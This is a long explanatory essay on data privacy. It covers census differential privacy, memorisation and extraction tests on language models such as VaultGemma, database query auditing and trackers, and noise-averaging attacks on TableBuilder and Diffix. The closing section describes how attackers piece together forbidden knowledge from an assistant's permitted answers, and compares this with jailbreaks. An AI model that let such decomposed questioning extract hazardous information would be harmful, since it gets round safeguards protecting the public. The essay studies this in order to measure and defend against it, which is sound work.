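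Opponents of the order reply that the Bureau could never have published exact figures in the same detail. Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, points out that the Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the reconstruction attack. He expects future releases without it to be either far less useful or very unsafe.

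Small places would lose the most detail. The Association of Public Data Users notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even county figures could be hard to publish. Schools that use counts of children by single year of age to plan might get only counts for five- or ten-year age groups.

According to the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), even critics of the methods used in 2020 have serious concerns about the order. A critic can think that the Bureau added too much noise to the block figures and still want it to use a little noise where the alternative is a blank table. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* also distinguishes experts' good-faith criticism of the 2020 figures from the political campaign against them.

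Dwork and colleagues believe politics explains the order. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. The complaint shows what one influential group wanted, but the order's only stated aims are accuracy and objectivity, and publishing a person's citizenship status would still be illegal.

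### Who should decide

The Data Foundation takes no position on the order, but it separates policy questions from statistical ones. In its view, accountable officials should decide how much risk to accept and how much accuracy to give up for protection, because these are questions of values. Statisticians should decide which method meets a given risk limit with the least loss of usefulness, which is a technical question. The foundation treats the order mainly as a legitimate policy choice about how far agencies may alter published values, though it concedes that the boundary between policy and statistics is unclear because the law also gives agencies the job of choosing suitable methods.

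APDU accepts that officials may put accuracy first, but argues persuasively that banning particular methods does not guarantee it. In the Bureau's tests of the 2020 system, noise changed a county's total population by less than two people on average. The order forbids a random error of that size, yet allows the Bureau to round the same total to the nearest thousand. If accuracy had been the only aim, the department could have set a maximum error and let the Bureau find the best way to stay within it.

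The department may reasonably prefer figures without random changes, even if they are less precise. But it can't make such figures both detailed and safe by ordering it. The Data Foundation describes this trade-off as a mathematical feature of publishing data about small groups, so an agency that stops adding noise has to protect people by using larger areas, publishing fewer cells or withholding tables.

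Likewise, AI developers and the governments that regulate them can decide how much help with a biological weapon they are willing to let a model give, but not how well a safeguard works. If a government banned data filtering because it removes useful biology along with the dangerous parts, developers would have to depend more on training models to refuse dangerous requests. That might work for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but refusals give an open-weight model little protection. Developers of open-weight models would then have to accept more risk or stop releasing their most capable models, so the ban would still hurt users, through either the added risk or the loss of those models.

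A rule that limits risk and leaves the method open avoids this problem, but only if someone can measure the risk. The Census Bureau could test its methods against the original census answers. An AI developer has no complete list of dangerous facts to test against, so a limit on the help a model may give would be much harder to enforce than a limit on the error in a county's population count.

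## A language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained from start to finish with differential privacy, the method the Census Bureau used in 2020. Anyone can download it. Its privacy budget is published, as the 2020 census's was, so outsiders can compare the protection the noise was meant to provide with how much training data appears in the model's output.

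### How much training text ordinary models give away

Researchers usually measure memorisation by the extraction rate. They take 100-token passages from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens of each and check whether it produces the other 50 word for word. The extraction rate is the fraction of passages for which it does.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. Even if the model gives every token a 90 per cent chance, the product is about 0.5 per cent. They counted a passage as extracted if the product was at least 0.1 per cent. As a check, they ran the test on books published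 after the models' training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations met the threshold.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. The share varied widely between books, and the model had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It was more likely than not to continue the text correctly for 43 per cent of the Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.12 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta.

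Commercial models have extra safeguards against copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The most successful runs recovered 95.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking. Most experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

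People who are not trying to extract anything see much less copied text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models against their entire training data. At most 3 outputs in 10,000 were long passages copied whole when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, compared with 14 to 52 when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as with those openings, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

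Memorization of personal details is harder to measure because a model can guess them. Anyone who knows a person's name and employer can often work out their work email address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested older multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the text that came just before each detail in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. In nearly all of these cases, the preceding text already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number one digit away from the phone number, and the rate was close to zero without such clues.

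Models also invent email addresses that look real. To avoid counting these as leaks, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares a model's output with 86,689 addresses known to be in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues for a broader check, running the same test on similar text that the model never saw. Ruggles and Van Riper called for much the same check on the census reconstruction when they asked how well guessing would have done.

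A second measure of risk is membership inference, or working out whether a particular passage was in the training data. This can do harm even if the attacker already has the passage. For example, if a hospital trained a model on its patients' letters, learning that a letter was included would reveal that its author was a patient. Researchers score an attack by how often it ranks a random training passage above a random outside one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Luo and colleagues tried eight attacks on passages containing email addresses, and all scored close to 0.5.

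### Why repeated text is easier to extract

Each time a passage appears in training, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make that passage more likely. Ten copies of a passage push the parameters in the same direction ten times, while the effects of unrelated passages partly cancel out. This helps explain why most of the training text that Barmina and colleagues extracted from unprompted models was licences, code and templates, which recur in many documents.

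Developers can therefore reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training, with almost no loss of information. But a program that looks for identical documents will miss a quotation that appears in many different ones. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book that quotes the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The model reproduced both quotations but none of the book's own text. Removing duplicates also doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorise the remaining text, because ordinary training doesn't limit the effect of a single passage.

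### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of passages and calculates a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the parameters so that the model predicts the passage better. The program averages the gradients, changes the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats with another batch. A passage with an unusual name may have a very large gradient, and so a large effect on the model.

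Private training first limits that effect by clipping gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit *C*, the program shrinks it to length *C* without changing its direction. When *C* is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

Next, the program adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to the total for each parameter. These numbers follow the same kind of bell-shaped distribution as the noise in the 2020 census, with a typical size of σ*C*. For a batch of *B* passages, the program then changes the parameters in proportion to

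(sum of clipped gradients + noise) / *B*.

The developer also keeps track of the privacy budget, since every step uses up a little of it. Usually, the developer fixes the budget and the number of steps in advance, then calculates how much noise is needed to stay within the budget.

The model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a σ of about 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 passages, over 100,000 steps. If *C* is 1, a single passage can move the total by at most 1 in any direction, and the noise in that direction is typically 0.61. This makes the effect of one passage hard to detect. But 1,000 passages in the batch that push in the same direction can move the total by up to 1,000, while the noise is still 0.61. The model can therefore learn what many passages have in common.

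However, the noise affects all of the model's billion parameters at once. Its total length is about 19,000 times that of the longest gradient that clipping allows, so the model would learn very little from small batches. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), which announced the model, advises developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

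Choosing the passages in each batch at random makes the privacy budget last longer. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion passages, so each passage had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch and was used about four times on average during training. An attacker doesn't know which steps used the passage, and most steps revealed nothing about it.

### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

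VaultGemma has an epsilon of at most 2.0, which means that including a passage in the training data can make any outcome of training at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The probability allowed for this limit to fail, called delta, is at most 1.1 in 10 billion. If the limit holds, someone who thought there was an even chance that the passage was included could be at most 88 per cent sure after studying the model.

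This guarantee looks much stronger than that of the 2020 census, where epsilon was about 18.2 for the redistricting tables. But the census protected a person's whole record, while VaultGemma protects a passage of 1,024 tokens, or about 780 words. Google cut long documents into several passages and packed short ones together. An address that appears in 20 passages therefore gets less protection than one that appears in a single passage.

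Even a single web page may have less protection than the reported epsilon suggests. Google included some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight, and it counted each copy separately. For a short document with seven copies, epsilon is 14, which allows the document's inclusion to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's text together would be better where a developer knows whose text it is. Developers usually don't know this for pages collected from the web.

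A company with its own private documents can take an existing model and apply differential privacy only to the fine-tuning. Sinha (2026) presented Google's tools for this in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* at a conference in June 2026. Private fine-tuning costs far less than training a new model, but it protects only the company's documents, so any personal details the original model memorised in pre-training remain in the model.

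Google does not appear to have released a larger successor to VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a model with private pre-training.

### The cost in knowledge

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. Scores are percentages.

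| | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Harder science questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Choosing how a scene continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Physical common sense | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| General knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier, a fair description given these figures. On the harder science questions, most of which offer four answers, it did little better than guessing. GPT-2's score on those questions is oddly high, above even Gemma 3's. VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 in general knowledge, where it answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly. Many of those questions depend on facts that few documents mention.

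Ramesh and colleagues had the models write encyclopedia articles, then used a program to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, the program found support for 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it. The program often disagreed with human checkers, but in a related experiment on private fine-tuning, both the program and the human checkers found more errors in the private model's articles.

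A privately trained model tends to make something up when it has not learned a fact. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spread a model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Unlike readers of a noisy census table, who know roughly how large its errors are, readers of a model's output get no warning that a sentence may be false.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear in training before a model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at an epsilon of 13 or below, the model learned none of them. These numbers don't apply to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at an epsilon of 2 because its very large batches made the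 noise relatively small.

### Looking for memorised text in VaultGemma

Google ran the standard 50-token test on VaultGemma with about a million passages from its training data and found no memorised text, even when up to a tenth of the continuation could differ. The same kind of test detected memorised text in every ordinary Gemma model. On the model's information page, *vaultgemma-1b*, Google calls VaultGemma's result strong evidence that the method works.

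But a random sample consists mostly of passages that have few copies in the training data, and even ordinary models seldom reproduce those. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose about 14,500 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 per cent of them exactly. Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, reproduced 10.7 per cent, and Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large but was trained on similar data, reproduced 10.9 per cent.

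Google's result is consistent with this one. The guarantee covers one passage at a time. For five copies of a passage, epsilon is 10, which allows the copies to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. Private training reduced memorisation of repeated text by less than a third, and some of that reduction may be because VaultGemma learned less overall.

Diwan and colleagues also asked the model for contact details 200 times, using common first names, and two of the answers matched real people. They could not tell whether the model had memorised these details, because Google has not published the training data.

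### Why the guarantee does not cover hazardous knowledge

Suppose a dangerous fact appears in 100 passages. To compare the model with one that never saw the fact, imagine removing the passages one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to e<sup>ε</sup>, and the factors multiply. For *k* passages, the limit is

e<sup>ε</sup> × e<sup>ε</sup> × … × e<sup>ε</sup> = e<sup>*k*ε</sup>.

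With an epsilon of 2 and 100 passages, the effective epsilon is 200. The factor e<sup>200</sup> has 87 digits, so in practice the privacy bound does not limit how much the model can learn from the passages.

The allowance for failure grows as well. After *k* removals it is

δ × (1 + e<sup>ε</sup> + e<sup>2ε</sup> + … + e<sup>(*k*−1)ε</sup>).

With VaultGemma's figures, this exceeds 1 at the thirteenth passage. No probability can be greater than 1, so the formula guarantees no protection from then on. A more detailed calculation based on the actual noise might extend the guarantee to a few more passages, but not to a fact that appears in hundreds of papers.

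VaultGemma is meant to work this way. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model should contain essentially no information about a fact that appears in only one passage, but should generally be able to supply one that appears in many. Otherwise it could not learn that Paris is the capital of France. Differential privacy separates information by how rare it is, and dangerous facts can be rare or common.

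A developer could add enough noise to block facts that appear in 100 passages. But the noise would also block every harmless fact that is equally rare, and the model might still learn the most widely discussed dangerous facts. The developer could instead treat all the documents on a dangerous subject as a single protected unit, so that clipping limits their combined effect to that of one passage. That would require finding all the documents, and a developer who had found them could leave them out of the training data instead.

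### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

Copyright researchers have proposed a guarantee based on leaving out chosen works. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call it near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work, they imagine a "safe" model whose developer trained it without that work. The real model meets the standard if, for every prompt and every possible answer,

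P(real model gives the answer) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × P(safe model gives the answer),

where *k* is a small number. A safe model would almost never produce a page of a novel word for word by chance, so the real model would almost never do so either.

They also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and trains a model on each. For every possible answer, the combined system takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they total 1. If a novel was in the first half, the second model gives its text a tiny probability, and so does the combined system. If the smaller probabilities add up to 0.5 before scaling, the system doubles them, so no answer is more than twice as likely as it would be from the model that never saw the work, and *k* is 1. A novel quoted at length in the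 other half could still get through, so this method also depends on removing duplicates.

Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist, showed that a model can meet this standard and still let users copy a work word for word, and he proposed a replacement in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025). To see how the original standard can fail, suppose a book is stored as a long string of ones and zeros. When someone asks for any one of these digits, the real model always answers correctly, while the safe model guesses and is right half the time. The real model is only twice as likely to give the right answer, so *k* is 1. But the standard limits each answer separately and not their combined effect, so a user can get the whole book by asking for every digit in turn.

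Cohen's replacement is named after a practice in the computer industry. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does but never lets them see the original, so any similarity in the result can't be copying. Cohen's definition compares the real model with a hypothetical one trained without certain copyrighted works. If the user working with the hypothetical model would have only a small probability, β, of producing something substantially similar to those works, the probability of copying with the real model must stay below a limit, κ, that depends on β.

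Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this protection if the developer has removed duplicates of the copyrighted works. The limit applies to the trained model itself, so it holds however many questions the user asks. Suppose a user would have a one-in-a-million chance of copying a short poem from a model trained without it. At an epsilon of 2, training on the poem could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, provided the poem fits in one protected passage and appears only once. A novel of 77,000 words fills about 100 of VaultGemma's passages, so epsilon for the whole book is about 200 even if the training data contains only one copy.

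Neither standard would do much about hazardous knowledge. Cohen's protects users who are unlikely to copy by accident, but someone who wants to build a weapon will ask for the dangerous information directly. Copyright also protects an author's wording but not the ideas, so the engineers may read the description, whereas the description of a weapon is the dangerous part.

Splitting the training data doesn't help either, because a fact that appears in hundreds of papers will be in both halves. The two models, each trained on one half, will both give it a high probability, and so will the combined system. The developer could put every relevant paper in the same half, but the other half would then be a filtered training set, and a model trained on it alone would be safer than the combination.

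## Refusing questions put to statistical databases

A statistical database answers questions about groups of people but never shows an individual record. A researcher might ask a hospital's database how many patients over 60 have diabetes, or a university's database for the average salary in physics. The operator can leave the data exact and protect people by refusing to answer some questions. This is difficult because even harmless-looking totals contain traces of the records behind them, as Denning and Schlorer point out in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*.

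### One salary from two totals

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) illustrates the problem with an invented college that has 12 people on its payroll. One of them, Dodd, is the only female professor of computer science, so the total salary of female computer science professors is Dodd's salary.

The obvious defence is to set a minimum group size, for example by refusing any question about fewer than two people. The system must then also refuse questions about more than ten, because a user could otherwise find Dodd's figure by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone.

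Dodd's salary is still easy to find. The system will give the total salary of the five women ($90,000) and of the four women who are not computer science professors ($75,000). The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary. The user can subtract the number of people in each group, 5 minus 4, to confirm that nobody else fits the description.

*Inference Control* mentions a real laboratory where only one full professor was a woman. Anyone who knew the number of full professors could have worked out her salary from the average salary of all of them and the average for the men.

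Denning and colleagues call the group of four women a tracker, because it helps the user track down facts about Dodd. They also found a general tracker, which works against everyone in the database. If the system refuses questions about fewer than *k* of its *n* people, or more than *n* − *k*, any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do. To get the total for a forbidden group *C*, the user calculates

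total(*C* or *T*) + total(*C* or not *T*) − total(everyone).

The first two terms count everyone once and the members of *C* twice, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. In the college, *k* is 2 and the seven men can serve as *T*. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. The system won't give the total for everyone, but the user can add the men's $104,000 to the women's $90,000 to get $194,000. Subtracting this from the sum of the first two totals, $209,000, again gives Dodd's earnings as $15,000.

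Raising the minimum blocks the general tracker only when *k* is more than a quarter of *n*, and even then other methods may work. With a minimum of four, the college's system would answer questions only about groups of four to eight people. It would still report that the four mathematicians gave $900 in political contributions and that the mathematicians and Dodd together gave $950, which reveals that Dodd gave $50.

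Trackers are also easy to find in real data. The German researcher Jan Schlörer took 100 medical records at random and found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of them. A user who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a tracker within 1,024 questions, the number of possible combinations of those facts. Denning and colleagues noted that a database with more varied people is more useful to researchers but also more likely to have a tracker.

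### Checking each question against earlier answers

A minimum group size fails because the system checks each question separately. *Secure Databases* (1979) made a similar criticism of ordinary access controls, which keep no record of the information a system has already released.

Query auditing takes earlier answers into account. The system computes the answer to each new question and checks whether that answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would determine anyone's protected value. If it would, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise, it gives the answer and records it for later checks.

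Suppose a database holds three salaries, in thousands of dollars: Ann's is 40, Ben's is 50 and Cara's is 60. A user asks for the total of Ann's and Ben's, then for the total of Ben's and Cara's. The system answers both questions, which gives the user two equations:

*a* + *b* = 90

*b* + *c* = 110

These don't determine any of the salaries. Ben might earn 50, or he might earn 30, with Ann earning 60 and Cara 80.

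The user then asks for the total of Ann's and Cara's salaries, which is 100. The system refuses, because adding the first two equations and subtracting this one would give 2*b* = 100, so Ben's salary would be 50. It would also refuse to give the total of all three salaries, because subtracting 90 from 150 would leave Cara's salary.

The number of answers a user gets depends on the order of the questions. A user who started with the total of all three would get only that answer, while a user who started with pairs would get two.

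The test's reliability also depends on its assumptions about what the user knows. If the user is Ann, she learns Ben's salary from the first answer and Cara's from the second. To prevent this, the system would have to treat Ann's own salary as an answer she already has and refuse her first question.

### How hard the test is

For sums of numbers that can take any value, the test is ordinary algebra. A computer checks whether the equations can be combined to leave only one unknown, and it can do this quickly even with thousands of equations.

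Questions about the highest value in a group are easy to check too. In an example from Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, the higher of two people's values is 9, and the higher of the first person's and a third person's is 4. The first person's value can't be more than 4, so the second person's must be 9. To catch this, the system records for each person the lowest answer given for any group they belong to, which is the most their value can be. If only one member of a group could have the group's highest value, the answer exposes that member.

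Counts of yes-or-no facts are much harder. Suppose four people, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, each have a 1 if they have a criminal record and a 0 if they don't. Shmatikov gives three answers:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1

*y* + *z* = 1

*x* + *z* = 1

These equations would have infinitely many solutions if the unknowns could be any numbers, but each unknown here is either 0 or 1. The last two equations show that *x* and *y* are equal. They can't both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2, so both are 0, and *w* and *z* must be 1. Under the algebra that works for salaries, these answers would have counted as safe, although they expose all four people.

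Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this version of the test is coNP-complete, so no known method is always quick, as with choosing which cells to suppress. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, extended the result to every kind of question about data with a limited number of possible values. They worked out which kinds have a quick test and showed that the rest are coNP-complete, assuming a conjecture that mathematicians proved in 2017.

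An operator may also want a warning before a value is completely exposed, for instance when the answers have narrowed it to two or three possibilities. Jonsson and Krokhin found that adding this protection can turn a quick test into a hard one.

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a faster check for yes-or-no data. The system looks for pairs of people who have opposite values and who belonged to the same groups in every question so far. Swapping their values would change none of the totals, so nobody can tell from the totals which person's value is yes. If everyone belongs to such a pair, the totals are safe to release. If not, they may still be safe, but the system refuses anyway, so users lose some harmless answers.

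### Users who pool their answers

Suppose one user of the college's database asks for the total salary of the five women, and a colleague asks for the total for the four who are not computer science professors. A system that keeps a separate history for each user will answer both, and the two users can subtract one total from the other to get the salary of the fifth woman. *Inference Control* regards this problem as usually insurmountable. An operator can hardly ever be sure that users aren't working together, or that one person hasn't registered under two names. Someone else may also gain access to an honest user's account later.

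A single history for all users would prevent pooling, but one person's questions could then block answers that others need. Once someone had been given the total of Ann's, Ben's and Cara's salaries, no one else could get the total for any two of them. The history would also grow faster, and the time needed to check it often grows exponentially.

Pooling also affects newer systems. Some AI services search a customer's private documents before answering, and add noise to the search to limit the privacy loss through each account. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) shows that when *k* of the same customer's accounts work together, the leak grows in proportion to √*k*. A hundred accounts could therefore learn roughly ten times as much as the limit for one account implies.

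### When the refusal gives the secret away

Even if the test is quick and every user works alone, the refusals themselves can reveal protected values. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) drew attention to this problem, and Shmatikov's slides give Nissim's example of it. The system has already disclosed that three people's salaries total $15,000, and a user now asks for the highest of the three.

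If the highest salary is $6,000, the system can answer safely. The user learns that someone earns $6,000 but not who, and the other two salaries could be $4,000 and $5,000 or many other amounts. The same is true of any highest salary above $5,000. The highest salary can't be below $5,000, because three salaries below that amount would add up to less than $15,000. The only dangerous answer is exactly $5,000, which would reveal that all three people earn that amount.

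So the system refuses only when everyone earns $5,000, and a user who gets a refusal learns all three salaries. A chat assistant could make the same mistake by refusing to discuss a user's guess only when the guess was right.

A refusal can also become revealing later. In another of Nissim's examples, three people have test scores between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any answer that would narrow a score to a one-point range. A user asks for the sum of the first two scores, and the system refuses. The two scores must therefore be both between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third scores, and the system answers 50. That rules out the higher range, so the first two scores are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. The answer was harmless by itself, but combined with the refusal it exposed all three people. The system missed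 this because its history didn't include what the refusal had revealed.

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is to decide whether to refuse a question without looking at the true data. The system considers every set of values that fits its earlier answers, and refuses if the new answer would expose someone in any of those sets. A user who knows the rule can run the same check and predict the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new. The researchers call this simulatable auditing because the user can simulate the system's decision.

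This approach leads to many unnecessary refusals. A total of $15,000 is consistent with all three people earning $5,000, so once the system has given that total, it must refuse to give the highest salary whatever the true figures are, even though the answer would almost always be harmless.

How many extra questions this makes the system refuse depends on the data. It adds no refusals for sums of numbers that can take any value, because whether a new total exposes someone depends only on who is in each group. The system would refuse the third question about Ann, Ben and Cara whatever they earned.

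For yes-or-no data, the rule makes the database nearly useless. Any group might consist entirely of people with a yes in their record, and the true count would then expose all of them. A system that decides whether to refuse without looking at the true data would therefore have to refuse even the first question. If it looked at the data, it could answer most questions, but its refusals might reveal private information. Operators can avoid this choice only by accepting answers that reveal a little or by giving up exact answers.

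*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a method that handles queries for sums, highest values and lowest values together without letting refusals reveal anything.

### TableBuilder

Some operators instead answer most questions and add noise to the answers. The Australian Bureau of Statistics does this with TableBuilder, a website where people can make their own tables from national census data.

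*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) explains that TableBuilder hides very small counts and adds a small random whole number, positive or negative and within a fixed limit, to each count. If it chose a new random number every time, a user could repeat a question and average the answers until the noise cancelled out. TableBuilder therefore uses the same number whenever a question covers exactly the same people, however the user words it.

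Asghar and Kaafar found that this doesn't stop users from averaging out the noise, because they can ask about different groups whose true counts are related, and each group has its own noise. They tested this on a copy of TableBuilder's method with invented data, because they considered the real census too sensitive. The noise was at most 2 in either direction, and the system hid counts of 4 or less. They tried to recover the true counts for all 107 values of one characteristic. With 100 questions per value they got 104 right, and with 400 they got all 107, including the six small counts the system had hidden.

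They also tried 32,561 real records from the 1994 US census data, asking how many people were of each age. Even with noise of up to 5 in either direction, 500 questions per age recovered more than 93 per cent of the counts exactly.

Recovering all 107 counts in the first test took about 43,000 questions. The real website had no interface for programs, so an attacker would have needed a script to send that many, and the Bureau might have noticed. But someone interested in one small group would have needed only a few hundred questions.

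Larger noise would help, but no fixed limit on its size is enough if users can keep asking questions. Asghar and Kaafar calculated that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions need ten times as much noise. They also considered auditing the questions, but concluded that an attack can look like ordinary research. An analyst comparing the numbers of men and women in different occupations might ask many of the same questions, and an attacker could mix the revealing questions with innocent ones. A cap on the number of questions would have to be low enough to hinder honest users.

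### Diffix

Diffix is a commercial system that sits between an analyst and a company's database. Its developer, Aircloak, promised an unlimited number of questions and little noise in the answers. Paul Francis, who helped design Diffix, later criticised the Census Bureau's reconstruction experiment.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes the "sticky noise" used by Aircloak's Diffix system. Diffix adds two random numbers to the answer for each condition in a question. One depends only on the condition, so it is the same every time that condition appears. The other also depends on which people the question covers. A question about 37-year-old men in one postcode has three conditions, which gives the count a typical error of about 2.4. Diffix also refuses to give very small counts, and it varies the cut-off at random so that users can't tell exactly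 where it is.

Aircloak invited researchers to attack Diffix between December 2017 and May 2018, with prizes of up to $5,000. It gave them five datasets to query through the system, full copies of those datasets for analysis, and documentation of the design.

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) tried to find out which clients in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank had loans with a particular status. They took four ranges of client numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 clients, and asked 3,500 questions about each range. The answers were typically off by about 4, but the researchers recovered every client's loan status in all four ranges. Nissim and Dinur had proved 15 years earlier that such an attack was possible in principle.

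The researchers already knew which client numbers were in the table, so they ran a simulation to see whether an attacker could discover them. Of 100 possible numbers, 12 belonged to real clients, and the method found 11 of them with no false positives. In further simulations, accuracy fell slowly as noise increased. With 100 people and 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99 per cent only when the typical error reached 5, and below 95 per cent only when it reached 7.

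Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible score under the contest's rules. It said that only two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both weaknesses. It also restricted the kinds of questions users could ask.

Gadotti and colleagues found a different weakness in the noise itself. Part of the noise depends on who is in the group, so it reveals information about those people. Their hypothetical attacker knows several facts about someone in the database and wants to learn one more. In four real datasets, the attack worked on at least 93 per cent of people and gave the right answer 93.3 to 97.1 per cent of the time. It needed a median of 304 questions per person.

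A limit on the number of questions would not have prevented this. A version of the attack that used at most 32 questions per person could be used on only 55.4 per cent of people, but its inferences about them were right 91.7 per cent of the time. Aircloak had reported that the French data protection authority considered Diffix's output anonymous under European law. Gadotti and colleagues argued that Diffix alone did not meet the European definition, because an outsider could still infer private facts about individuals.

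*Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later, simpler version of Diffix that no longer lets users choose which people a count includes. Cohen and Nissim's attack depended on that choice, but so does much ordinary research. An analyst can still get counts for the categories in the data, but can't pick out a group that those categories don't describe.

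## Chat assistants and dangerous answers pieced together from permitted ones

A statistical database can refuse to give one person's salary and still give two totals from which a user can work it out. Similarly, a chat assistant may refuse a dangerous question but answer a series of ordinary ones that together supply much of the same knowledge. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) used ideas from privacy research to describe this problem, measure it and work out what would be lost by preventing it.

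### Forcing an answer and inferring one

Most tests of an assistant's safeguards try to force a single forbidden reply. A tester writes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the safeguards, and a judge decides whether the reply is in the set forbidden for that question. The assistant counts as secure if it never gives a forbidden reply.

Glukhov and colleagues use the term "inferential adversary" for an attacker who infers the answer to a forbidden question from permitted replies. The attacker asks other questions and uses the replies to become more confident of the forbidden answer. The attack can therefore succeed partially, and how far it succeeds depends on what the attacker believed at the start.

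Suppose a company's assistant may not say whether the firm's new office will be in Bordeaux, Lyon, Hamburg or Munich. An employee asks whether the new staff will need to speak French, then whether the office will be near a port, and the assistant says yes to both. Only Bordeaux fits both replies, but neither reply names a city, so a filter that looks for city names would let them through.

Glukhov and colleagues tested guarded models on questions from WMDP, a quiz used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and found that permitted questions drew out more forbidden knowledge than a common jailbreak did. An assistant can therefore do well on the usual tests and still reveal forbidden knowledge through its answers to permitted questions.

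### Measuring the leak

To measure the leak, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before the conversation, *p*<sub>0</sub>, with the confidence afterwards, *p*<sub>1</sub>. They define impermissible information leakage as

leakage = *p*<sub>1</sub> × ln(*p*<sub>1</sub> / *p*<sub>0</sub>),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is 0.009 × ln 9, or about 0.02.

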